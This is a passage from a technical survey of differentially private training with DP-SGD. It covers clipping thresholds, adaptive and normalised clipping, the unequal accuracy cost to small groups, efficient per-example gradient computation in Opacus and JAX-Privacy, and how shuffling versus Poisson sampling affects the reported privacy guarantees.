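To see whether real gradients are symmetric, Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and projected the per-example gradients onto random planes. The projections were lopsided before training and grew more symmetric over the epochs. This evidence comes from only two small networks, and the symmetry was judged by eye. Chen and colleagues also note that recurrent language models do best with a C of about 10, which may mean that those models' gradients are less symmetric.

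One remedy for lopsided gradients is to add Gaussian noise to each gradient before clipping, in addition to the noise added afterward. The bias falls with the square of the scale of this extra noise, but the variance of the updates rises. In tests on the data points −3 and 3, on the lopsided set −3, −3 and 9, and on a ten-dimensional problem with 10,000 points, plain DP-SGD settled away from the optimum and the modified version reached it. The extra noise provides no privacy by itself.

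Other analyses bound the probability that a run goes badly, not the average outcome. These used to require a clipping level C that grows with the number of steps, which would make the noise σC grow too. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) gave the first such analysis that works with an arbitrary C.

Another option is to constrain every layer of the network so that its gradients cannot exceed a known length. Such networks need no clipping, but the constraint limits the functions they can represent (Sedrakyan, Grosshans and Kashefi, 2026, *Private training in quantum machine learning*).

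### Choosing C

Abadi and colleagues recommend setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. In the earlier worked step, the three gradients had lengths 5, 1 and 10, so the median is 5. Raising C from 2 to 5 reduces the angle between the clipped and the true average from 19 to about 15 degrees, but the noise per coordinate rises from 2 to 5. Computing the median from the private data leaks some information about that data, which can be avoided by using similar public data.

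The best value of C varies widely. Bu and colleagues list results in which C = 0.1 was best for fine-tuning the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and C = 1 for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet, one network's accuracy fell from 45% at the best C to 31% when they doubled C and to 0.1% when they quadrupled it.

Much of this sensitivity comes from how C interacts with the learning rate. When C is smaller than the norm of nearly every gradient, the clipped sum and the noise are both proportional to C, so doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. In the GPT-2 experiments, clipping shortened every gradient at every step. People who tune DP-SGD therefore have to search over C and the learning rate together.

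In theory, C should also be smaller when the privacy guarantee is stronger, because the noise is larger. But when Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, a larger C performed better under strong privacy.

### Adjusting C during training

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, automated the median rule. They worked on federated learning, in which phones or other devices train on their own data and send model updates to a server. Each device clips its whole update, instead of one example's gradient, before the server adds the updates up, but the method also protects single examples if every user holds just one. After each round, the server changes C by the rule

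$$C \leftarrow C \cdot \exp\!\left(-\eta_C(\tilde b - \gamma)\right)$$

where b̃ is a noisy estimate of the fraction of updates that were no longer than C, γ is the target fraction (0.5 for the median) and η_C = 0.2 sets the speed. If 70% of the updates are shorter than C, the threshold falls by about 4%. If all of them are longer, it rises by about 10%, so a threshold that starts ten times too low catches up in about 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues recommend starting low, because a C that starts too high can swamp the model with noise.

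The count of short updates reveals information about the users, so it needs noise too. Its sensitivity is small because one user changes it by at most 1, or by ½ if each user's 0 or 1 is shifted to −½ or ½. With 100 users per round and a total noise multiplier of 1, protecting the count raises the noise on the updates by only 0.5%.

Andrew and colleagues compared the median rule with the best of five fixed thresholds on six tasks. The median rule matched or slightly beat the best fixed threshold on five. On the sixth, a logistic regression on data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, it scored 51.5, against 56.1 for the best fixed threshold. That threshold, 16, was the smallest they tried, and raising it to the next, 27.3, lowered the validation score from 55.1 to 51.8. These runs used noise multipliers of 0.1 or less, which gives little privacy with 100 users per round. They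 argue that the results would carry over to a population of a million, where thousands of users per round would allow much more noise.

Setting C to the median gradient length does not remove the bias, and can make it worse. With the data points 0, 0 and 9, two of the three gradients have length θ, so the median is θ. When θ is below 4.5, clipping at C = θ turns the gradients into θ, θ and −θ. Their sum pushes θ down, C falls with it, and both shrink towards zero. With C fixed at 1, θ would settle at 0.5, which is closer to the true mean of 3. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) gives a general analysis, finds a bias similar to that of a constant threshold, and proposes a schedule that changes the quantile and the step size during training. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) also recommends varying the quantile, and notes that a higher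 quantile reduces the bias but adds noise, since the noise is proportional to C.

*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gradient lengths without a separate noisy count. If a gradient has length 0.5C, a vector of length up to about 0.87C can be attached to it at right angles without the combined length exceeding C. SlaClip uses this room, called the clipping slack, to add a few extra coordinates to each gradient. It fills more of them for shorter gradients and none for a gradient of length C, and the extended vector's length never exceeds C. The program then sums the extended vectors and adds the usual noise to every coordinate. With five extra coordinates, their noisy sums give a rough estimate of how many gradients are shorter than C/5, 2C/5 and so on. Because the sensitivity is still C, each step uses exactly as much of the privacy budget as in plain DP-SGD.

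SlaClip uses this picture to adjust the target fraction as well as C. A fixed target of one half works poorly once many examples have very small gradients, which often happens late in training. Zou and colleagues report that, at matched privacy budgets, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy among private methods in every setting they tried and depended less on the starting value of C.

### Normalising every gradient

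Bu and colleagues removed C altogether. If the best thresholds are so small that clipping shortens nearly every gradient to length C, then clipping is almost the same as giving every gradient the same length. Since C then acts only through the learning rate, it can be fixed at 1. With optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update by the size of past ones, C cancels out completely. Their preferred version, AUTO-S, is

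$$\frac{g}{\|g\| + \gamma}$$

with a small constant γ, by default 0.01 (unrelated to the quantile above). The result is always shorter than 1, so noise of standard deviation σ gives the same guarantee as before. Without γ, a tiny gradient would have the same influence as a huge one and training could stall in the lazy region. With it, the result shrinks to zero along with the gradient. Bu and colleagues proved that AUTO-S converges at the same asymptotic rate as ordinary SGD, but under the assumption of symmetric deviations. On the data points 0, 0 and 9, which violate it, AUTO-S settles at about 0.01 instead of 3.

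The gains in accuracy are small. Averaged over five runs, AUTO-S reached 98.15% on MNIST at ε = 3, compared with 98.04% for ordinary clipping, and 92.70% compared with 92.44% on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network at ε = 2. AUTO-S usually did slightly better on language tasks too, though on one of them RoBERTa-base scored 86.91% with AUTO-S and 87.42% with ordinary clipping. The larger benefit is in tuning, which Bu and colleagues estimate takes a fifth of the computation because only the learning rate is left to search.

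Normalising gives small gradients a lot of weight. AUTO-S multiplies a gradient of length 0.01 by 50, but one of length 1 by only 0.99. DP-PSAC, a 2023 variant whose formula appears in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026), multiplies g by C/(‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)). With C = 1 and r = 0.01, it multiplies the smaller gradient by about 2 and the larger by 0.99, which keeps the sum closer to that of the unclipped gradients. *Adaptive Sigmoid Clipping for Balancing the Direction–Magnitude Mismatch Trade-off* (Moradi Kalarde, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the distorted direction of the summed gradient to these unequal factors.

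### The unequal cost to small groups

In the example with 0, 0 and 9, the bias falls entirely on the point at 9, which is rare and far from the others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found the same pattern in real networks in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of MNIST training images of the digit 8, and only that digit, from 5,851 to 500. They trained a convolutional network with 431,000 parameters for 60 epochs, with C = 1, a noise multiplier of 0.8 and batches of 256, for an ε of 6.23. They also trained with clipping alone and with noise alone to separate their effects.

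| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its images, fell only from 99% to 98%. Clipping and noise together lowered accuracy on the 8s much more than either did alone. A batch of 256 contains two or three 8s on average. Their clipped gradients add up to a length of at most about 2.3, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. A digit with 6,000 images contributes about 28 gradients per batch, so the same noise matters far less. Without clipping, the 8s could make up for their small number with long gradients, since the network classifies them badly. In ordinary training their average gradient started with a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. Under DP-SGD it reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs,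 but clipping at 1 discarded almost all of that length.

Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. The usual remedy for a rare class is to show its examples more often or give them more weight. This conflicts with the privacy proof because an example that counts twelve times can change the sum by up to 12C.

The effect appeared in other tasks too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned ones. They also trained a classifier to tell positive from negative tweets, using 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and accuracy fell mostly on the smaller group. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model classified reptiles well in a set of nature photographs where they were relatively rare.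 *SoftAdaClip* (2025) points to gradient length as a cause, because a single threshold removes more from a group whose gradients are longer. It proposes a smoother form of clipping.

Adapting C can widen the accuracy gap between classes. In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025), Zhao, Rehn and Heikkilä found that adaptive clipping often shrinks C to tiny values to suit a majority that the model already fits well. They put a lower bound on C and tested it on a version of MNIST with unequal classes and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The bound raised the accuracy of the worst class by 5 percentage points over a constant C, 7 over automatic clipping and more than 10 over unbounded adaptive clipping. The lower bound must also be tuned, and tuning it on the private data weakens the privacy guarantee.

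## Computing a separate gradient for every example

Clipping requires the length of each example's gradient, but neural network software normally computes only the sum of the gradients over a batch. In 2016, computing the separate gradients required special code that worked only for some kinds of layer. Computing them still accounts for most of the extra computing time that DP-SGD takes.

### Why frameworks return only the sum

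A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix W to get z = hᵀW, then applies a nonlinear function to z and passes the result to the next layer. Back-propagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards from the loss and computes an error vector e for each layer, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The weight Wₖₗ, which connects input k to output l, affects the loss only through the term hₖWₖₗ in zₗ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wₖₗ is hₖeₗ. The gradient with respect to W for one example is therefore the outer product h eᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row k and column l is hₖeₗ.

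For a batch, the program stacks the input vectors as the rows of a matrix H and the errors as the rows of a matrix E. The batch gradient is

$$H^\top E = \sum_i h_i e_i^\top$$

A graphics processor (GPU) computes the summed gradient for a batch as one matrix multiplication, which adds up the examples' gradients without storing them separately in memory. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) demonstrates this with a four-weight linear model in TensorFlow, the framework that Abadi and colleagues used. For two examples, TensorFlow returns only the sum of their gradients.

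The simplest workaround is to loop over the examples with a batch size of one. This gives correct gradients but leaves most of the GPU idle, because a GPU is fast only when it does many operations at once. In *Opacus*, Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues (2021) timed one such program on MNIST with a convolutional network of 26,010 parameters. It took about 110 seconds per epoch at every batch size from 16 to 2,048, while ordinary training took 5.8 seconds at a batch size of 16 and 0.11 seconds at 2,048. The loop was about 19 times slower at the smallest batch size and about 1,000 times slower at the largest, which is a problem because DP-SGD works best with large lots.

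### Goodfellow's method

Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed how to get the lengths almost for free, a year before co-writing the DP-SGD paper. The stated purpose was importance sampling, which trains more often on examples with large gradients. The squared length of h eᵀ is the sum of the squares of its entries, and this sum factorises:

$$\sum_k \sum_l h_k^2 e_l^2 = \Big(\sum_k h_k^2\Big)\Big(\sum_l e_l^2\Big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|h e^\top\| = \|h\|\,\|e\|$$

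Back-propagation already computes both vectors. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and the batch holds two examples:

| Example | h | e | Length of h | Length of e | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 2) | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's gradient has the rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (6, 8). The squares of its entries add up to 225, which is 15².

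If this layer is the whole network and C = 5, A's scaling factor is 1/3 and B's is 1. The program shrinks A's error to (1, 1.33), leaves B's unchanged and repeats the multiplication HᵀE. The result has the rows (1, 1.33), (2.6, 3.47) and (2, 2.67), which is the sum of the two clipped gradients, though the program never computed either one separately. In a network with several layers, the program adds up the squared lengths of each example's gradients across the layers and compares the square root of the total with C.

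The saving grows with the width of the layer. In the 2016 MNIST network, the first layer has 61 inputs, counting the bias, and 1,000 outputs. One example's gradient for that layer has 61,000 entries, but its length depends on only 1,061 numbers. For m examples and n layers of width p, back-propagation takes on the order of mnp² operations, and computing the lengths adds only about mnp.

The method requires the loss to depend on the weights only through z, so a penalty on large weights needs separate treatment. It also requires that no example affect another's loss. Batch normalisation breaks this second condition because it rescales each example's values with statistics from the whole batch. No example then has a gradient of its own, and the PyTorch library Opacus rejects networks that use batch normalisation.

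Abadi and colleagues built a TensorFlow operator, based on Goodfellow's report, that returned the full gradient of every example. They then clipped these gradients with ordinary operations, and described the slowdown as modest.

### Shared weights and the frozen convolutions

Their operator did not work for convolutional layers, the standard building block of image classifiers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image and uses the same weights at every position. In the 2016 network for CIFAR-10, the first layer's filters visit 576 positions in each image, so every weight affects the loss in 576 places. One example's gradient is then a sum of outer products over the positions t:

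$$g = \sum_t h_t e_t^\top$$

The length of a sum depends on the directions of its terms as well as their lengths. For example, two positions might have the same input, h = (1, 0). If their errors are both (1, 0), the gradient has length 2. If the errors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the two terms cancel and the gradient is zero. Goodfellow's formula gives a length of 1 for each term in both cases.

Abadi and colleagues avoided the problem by not training the convolutions privately. They trained a network of the same design on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public, then copied its convolutional weights and kept them fixed. Because these weights were not updated, they needed no clipping or noise. Earlier work had shown that convolutions learned on one set of images often work well on another. By the layer sizes they give, the convolutions held about 107,000 of the network's 1.14 million parameters,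 which left more than 90% for private training. Even so, the time per epoch rose from about 40 to 180 seconds.

The obstacle to computing per-example gradients was software. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) extended the calculation to convolutions using existing PyTorch functions. It also described a more general approach, suggested by Goodfellow in a 2017 forum thread, of making many copies of the model and running one example through each in parallel.

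### Lots, batches and memory

Storing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of memory. Yousefpour and colleagues estimate that ordinary training on a batch of b examples needs room for bF + 2P numbers, where P is the number of parameters and F is the space that one example's data and outputs take. Storing per-example gradients raises this to bF + (1 + b)P. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a model with 86.6 million parameters takes 346 megabytes, so a hundred take about 35 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of a large GPU of that time.

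This is why Abadi and colleagues split each lot into smaller batches and added the noise only once, at the end. Opacus does the same, calling the lot a "logical batch" and the smaller batches "physical batches". With a lot of 25,000 and batches of 35, adding noise after each batch would mean adding it 715 times instead of once, making the total noise about 27 times too large.

### Clipping without storing the gradients

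Splitting the lot saves memory but not time, and later methods avoid storing the gradients. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, trace the approach to Lee and Kifer. One backward pass finds the length nᵢ of each example's gradient. The program then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/nᵢ), treated as a constant, and runs a second backward pass on the sum of the rescaled losses. Scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so the second pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients. Lee and Kifer's version still computed each example's gradient to measure its length, but only one layer at a time.

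*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) removed that step too, with a technique named ghost clipping. It measures a gradient that sums over positions by the identity

$$\Big\|\sum_t h_t e_t^\top\Big\|^2 = \sum_{s,t} (h_s \cdot h_t)(e_s \cdot e_t)$$

For the two positions that cancel, the right side is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be. In a language model, the positions are words or word fragments. A text of T positions needs two T × T tables instead of a gradient as large as the weight matrix. In GPT-2, the matrix that represents the vocabulary has about 38 million entries, whereas T is at most 1,024, so each table has at most about a million. The paper gives a theoretical saving of at least a factor of 22. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) applied ghost clipping to convolutions,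 the layers that the 2016 operator could not handle.

A refinement called book-keeping saves the time of the second backward pass by keeping h and e from the first pass and computing the clipped sum directly from them, much as Goodfellow had proposed for fully connected layers. *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* also aims to avoid both the memory needed to store gradients and the time needed to repeat computation.

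Long texts cause a different problem because the tables grow with T², reaching ten billion entries each per example at 100,000 positions. Ullah and colleagues estimate the gradient's length instead. They multiply the errors by a random matrix with about 32 columns and measure the much smaller product, whose squared length is correct on average. If the estimate is too low, an example can keep a gradient longer than C, so the usual privacy proof does not apply. They proved a separate bound and found that it requires close to the same amount of noise as exact clipping. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, quality stayed at the usual level, memory use fell by up to 40%, and the computation for the largest layer halved.

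Weight sharing also complicates clipping in the many language models that use one matrix both to represent input words and to predict the next word. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that efficient clipping methods typically assume that the gradient's length can be computed separately for each group of parameters and then combined. A shared matrix receives gradients from both of its uses, and these can cancel or reinforce each other, as they do in a convolution.

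### Opacus and JAX-Privacy

Meta's Opacus can convert an existing PyTorch program to DP-SGD with about two added lines. It records h and e during training and uses them to compute the separate gradients for a whole batch at once. In 2021, Yousefpour and colleagues found that training with Opacus took 2 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary training on three small tasks, and 25 to 30 times as long on a recurrent network.

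Google's JAX-Privacy computes per-example gradients with vmap, a feature of the JAX framework that turns a function for one example into a function that handles many in parallel. It works for almost any layer without special formulas. Users can trade speed for memory by setting how many examples the program handles in parallel. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, chose this design over ghost clipping, which needs special code for each type of layer and is hard to check for errors. Balle and McKenna (2025), in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, announced version 1.0 and reported that Google had used JAX-Privacy components to train the language model VaultGemma.

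They also compared speeds on a single GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. For models of about 10 million parameters, private training was slower than ordinary training in the same framework by these factors:

| Network | JAX-Privacy | Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| State space | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Transformer | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The state space model and the transformer both process sequences. The developers of JAX-Privacy ran this test themselves, on dummy data and with default settings, so it probably understates how well Opacus can perform.

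### Lots of varying size

The privacy analysis assumes Poisson sampling, so the lot size varies from step to step. With 60,000 examples and an expected lot size of 600, the standard deviation is about 24. JAX gets much of its speed by compiling a program for data of a fixed shape, and it recompiles whenever the shape changes. Google's TPU chips accept only fixed shapes.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, solved this by setting a maximum size. They fill smaller lots with dummy examples of weight zero and drop random examples from larger ones. Dropping examples departs slightly from Poisson sampling, so they add to δ a term of

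$$T\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\Pr[\text{lot larger than the maximum}]$$

where T is the number of steps. With an expected lot of 600, a maximum of 800, 10,000 steps and ε = 2, the term is below 10⁻⁸, a tiny part of a δ of 10⁻⁵. The price is a third more computation, because the program also processes the dummies.

### The Helsinki measurements

The most detailed study of this overhead is *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Helsinki and the chipmaker NVIDIA. It received the Best Paper award in March 2026 at SaTML, the IEEE's conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, according to *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*, an article by the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). In the 2024 preprint, the researchers fine-tuned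 every parameter of pre-trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100. They used vision transformers with 5.7 to 631 million parameters and convolutional ResNets with 24 to 929 million. Each run took four steps on lots of about 25,000 examples, with proper Poisson sampling.

On an NVIDIA A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, Opacus processed examples 2.6 to 3.2 times more slowly than ordinary training for the transformers and 4 to 8 times more slowly for the ResNets. Wider layers increased the cost much more than additional layers did. The average times for one batch, with the same batch size in both cases, were:

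| Stage | Ordinary (ms) | Opacus (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 81 | 102 |
| Backward pass | 164 | 681 |
| Clipping and summing | 0 | 27 |
| Parameter update | 38 | 100 |

The backward pass, which computes the separate gradients, accounts for about 83% of the extra time. Clipping itself is cheap.

Private training also needed more memory. For the transformer with 86.6 million parameters, the largest batch that fitted on the A100 was 268 examples in ordinary training and 35 with Opacus. Ghost clipping raised it to 257, and book-keeping raised it to 209 and was slightly faster. These methods roughly halved the slowdown from privacy, but the libraries that offered them did not support the ResNets, where the slowdown was worst.

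Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues also wrote their own version in JAX. It always computes full batches and multiplies the surplus gradients by zero, so it wastes less than one batch per lot and avoids repeated compilation. It was about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch. The comparison is between different frameworks, and the versions may differ in more than speed, since private training for two epochs reached 80.1% accuracy in JAX and 87.3% with Opacus.

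Private training reached 69.2% of the ideal speed-up on up to 80 of the older V100 GPUs, while ordinary training reached 53.3%. The difference is partly because private training computes more slowly, so the GPUs exchange updates less often and the network between the machines slows them less.

### Models spread over many processors

Very large models do not fit on one GPU, so training programs split the parameters and gradients among several. Each GPU then holds only part of an example's gradient, and the GPUs must add their partial squared lengths before any of them can clip. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training on a language model with three billion parameters. It also reports that a standard splitting tool was incompatible with per-example clipping, so each GPU had to hold the entire model and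 used more than 80 gigabytes of memory.

Other software has overcome this limit. McKenna and colleagues report that Google has fine-tuned models of several billion parameters with JAX-Privacy on thousands of machines. *Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) adapts DP-SGD for split models and targets 1 to 100 billion trainable parameters.

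## Random lots and the sampling assumption

Clipping and noise protect an example in the steps that use it. Random sampling adds further protection because an attacker doesn't know which steps those are. How much it adds depends on how the program draws its lots, and most programs don't draw them the way the privacy calculation assumes.

### Why a random lot protects its members

Suppose that a step would be ε-differentially private if the example were certain to be in the lot, and that the program includes it only with probability q. Let P₁ be the probability of some outcome when the lot contains the example and P₀ the probability when it doesn't. On the dataset without the example, the outcome has probability P₀. On the dataset with it, the probability is (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁. Since P₁ is at most e^ε P₀,

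$$(1-q)P_0 + qP_1 \;\le\; \big(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)\,P_0$$

The step therefore satisfies differential privacy with the smaller value

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\big(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)$$

and any δ shrinks to qδ. The same bound also holds with the two datasets exchanged. With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, ε′ is about 0.017. This effect is called privacy amplification by sampling.

Abadi and colleagues quote the result in the simpler form ε′ = qε, which is accurate only when ε is small. It gives 0.01 in this example. At ε = 5 it gives 0.05, while the exact formula gives 0.91. For large ε, sampling subtracts about ln(1/q) from ε, or 4.6 at q = 0.01, so it adds little privacy to a step with very little noise.

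Amplification also lowers the attacker's chance of guessing right. At σ = 1, the chance is 69% for an example that is always in the lot, as worked out earlier, and 50.2% at q = 0.01. But the lots must stay secret. If the program published them, the attacker could find the steps that used the example and attack only those.

### Poisson sampling and shuffling

The formula assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program makes a separate random draw for every example at every step. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi and colleagues assumed these independent draws "for ease of analysis", but reported that in practice they randomly permuted the examples and split them into consecutive groups for efficiency.

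With lots of 600 from the 60,000 MNIST images, shuffling uses every image exactly once in 100 steps. Under Poisson sampling, an image may enter three of the 100 lots and has a 37% chance of entering none. Some programs reshuffle before every epoch, while others shuffle once and repeat the same order.

Shuffling is popular because it lets a program read a large dataset in order, while Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset and produces lots that vary in size. Unlike most common libraries, Opacus offers Poisson sampling. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, write that most implementations still shuffle their data but report the ε for Poisson sampling.

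### Three meanings of "adjacent"

Comparing Poisson sampling with shuffling requires a definition of adjacent datasets that suits both. Abadi and colleagues use add/remove adjacency, in which one dataset is the other plus one example. This suits Poisson sampling, because an extra example doesn't affect the draws for the others, but not shuffling, because adding one image to 60,000 leaves too many for 100 lots of 600.

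Under replacement adjacency, two datasets are adjacent if one can be made from the other by replacing one example. The datasets are the same size, but the sensitivity doubles from C to 2C, so the same training run has a larger ε.

Zero-out adjacency replaces one example with a "ghost" whose gradient is always zero, so the dataset stays the same size and the clipped sum changes by at most C. For Poisson sampling, the noisy sums have the same ε under zero-out as under add/remove adjacency, so researchers use zero-out to compare Poisson sampling with shuffling. Replacing an example amounts to zeroing it out and then filling its place with another, so an (ε, δ) guarantee under zero-out implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee under replacement. For example, ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ becomes ε = 2 with δ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same adjacency definition or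 have been converted to a common one.

### What the other examples reveal

Suppose an attacker learns exactly which other examples are in a lot. Under Poisson sampling, this doesn't help the attacker tell whether the target is there too, because the program samples the target independently of the others. But if every lot has exactly 600 examples, a lot with 599 others must contain the target. The attacker never sees the list of examples, but the other examples' gradients can leak part of it through the sum.

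Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, analyzed a third scheme, which draws a fresh lot of fixed size at every step. They proved that it needs exactly twice as much noise as Poisson sampling for the same guarantee under add/remove adjacency. In the worst case, with C = 1, the target's gradient is +1 and every other gradient is −1. When the target enters the lot, it replaces another example, so the sum rises by 2 instead of 1.

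Using lots of fixed size without doubling the noise can greatly increase ε. With σ = 0.8, a sampling rate of 0.001, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.96 for Poisson sampling and 15.26 for lots of fixed size. The gap is large because the fixed-size scheme behaves like Poisson sampling with σ = 0.4, and at low sampling rates ε rises steeply once σ falls below about 1. Even with δ a hundred times larger, ε for the fixed-size scheme is still 10.62.

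Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, studied shuffling over a single epoch of T lots. They used the same worst case, with a ghost replacing the target in the second dataset. If each lot has b members, an ordinary lot sums to −b. The lot with the target sums to −b + 2, and the lot with the ghost sums to −b + 1. Each sum also has noise of standard deviation σ. After adding b to every sum, the attacker must tell whether the one nonzero value among T − 1 zeros is a 2 or a 1, despite the noise.

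A simple attack is to guess that the target is in the data if the largest noisy sum exceeds some threshold c. The probabilities that this happens with the target and with the ghost are

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c-2}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\sigma}\right)^{T-1}, \qquad Q = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c-1}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\sigma}\right)^{T-1}$$

By the definition of differential privacy, δ must be at least P − e^ε Q for every c, which gives a lower bound on the privacy loss. With 10,000 lots, one epoch and δ = 10⁻⁶, the results were:

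| σ | ε for Poisson sampling | ε for shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, going through the data in a fixed order without shuffling gives an ε of about 11.00, so shuffling hides almost nothing. The attacker can often find the target's lot even after shuffling. At σ = 0.4, for example, the largest of 10,000 noise draws is usually about 1.5, so a sum that is 2 higher than the rest tends to stand out.

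Poisson sampling can be less private than a fixed order. Chua and colleagues proved that its δ is higher at a large enough ε, because by chance an example can enter several lots in one epoch. They also proved that shuffling is never worse than a fixed order. Their figures for shuffling are lower bounds on ε, so the true ε may be higher. The known upper bounds for shuffling are often no better than the fixed-order values at these settings.

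Chua and colleagues extended the bound to many epochs in *Scalable DP-SGD*, their second 2024 paper. If a program shuffles once and repeats the order for E epochs, the target's lot appears E times in the same position, and the attacker can average the noise. The bound is the same as for one epoch with noise σ/√E. By this bound, 100 epochs at σ = 4 are no safer than one epoch at σ = 0.4. Reshuffling before every epoch avoids this, but a gap from Poisson sampling remains.

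### Audits of shuffled training

The lower bounds apply to an idealised calculation on artificial data. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested the gap with privacy audits, which involve attacking the procedure many times and converting the success rate into a lower limit on ε.

They first took 101 combinations of settings from two papers, one by De and colleagues on image classifiers and one by Li and colleagues on language models. De and colleagues had stated that they shuffled and reported Poisson figures. Li and colleagues had not mentioned shuffling, but their code used PyTorch's standard data loader, which shuffles. Annamalai and colleagues simulated the noisy sums at these settings, without training a network, and found a substantial gap in two-thirds of them. The table shows four, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

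| Dataset | σ | Lots per epoch | Epochs | Reported ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The gap is largest for language models, which used little noise, and almost disappears for CIFAR-10, which used a high σ and only 11 lots per epoch. The 2016 settings lie between these cases. For 100 lots per epoch and 100 epochs at σ = 4, a normal approximation to Chua and colleagues' worst case gives an ε about 15% higher for shuffling than for Poisson sampling, if the program reshuffles before every epoch. At σ = 2, ε is about two-thirds higher.

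Annamalai and colleagues also audited real networks, training a small convolutional network on 10,000 Fashion MNIST images at a nominal ε of 1.0. With lots of 100, the audit gave an ε of at least 3.46. With lots of 1,000 it gave 0.96, which is below the nominal value and so shows no violation.

The attacker in these audits chose the target's gradient and planted a gradient pointing the opposite way in each of the other lots. An attacker who controlled only the target's gradient never exceeded the reported ε. The audits therefore don't show that an ordinary attacker learns more than the Poisson figure allows. But the 2016 guarantee is supposed to hold even if the attacker controls all the other training data, and against that attacker the reported figures are wrong.

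Careless shuffling can weaken privacy further. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer because the whole dataset doesn't fit in memory. At a nominal ε of 0.1, with 10,000 examples and a buffer of 1,000, the audited ε was 0.29, compared with 0.09 for full shuffling. Other programs split the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so the same examples stay together. That raised the audited ε to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found this order of operations in about 290 public code files, or 2.6% of those they searched. These files were for ordinary training, but a programmer who added privacy to one of them would have the same problem.

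### Poisson sampling with a maximum lot size

The direct remedy is to sample the way the proof assumes. Chua and colleagues' version, truncated Poisson sampling, pads or trims every lot to a fixed maximum size B.

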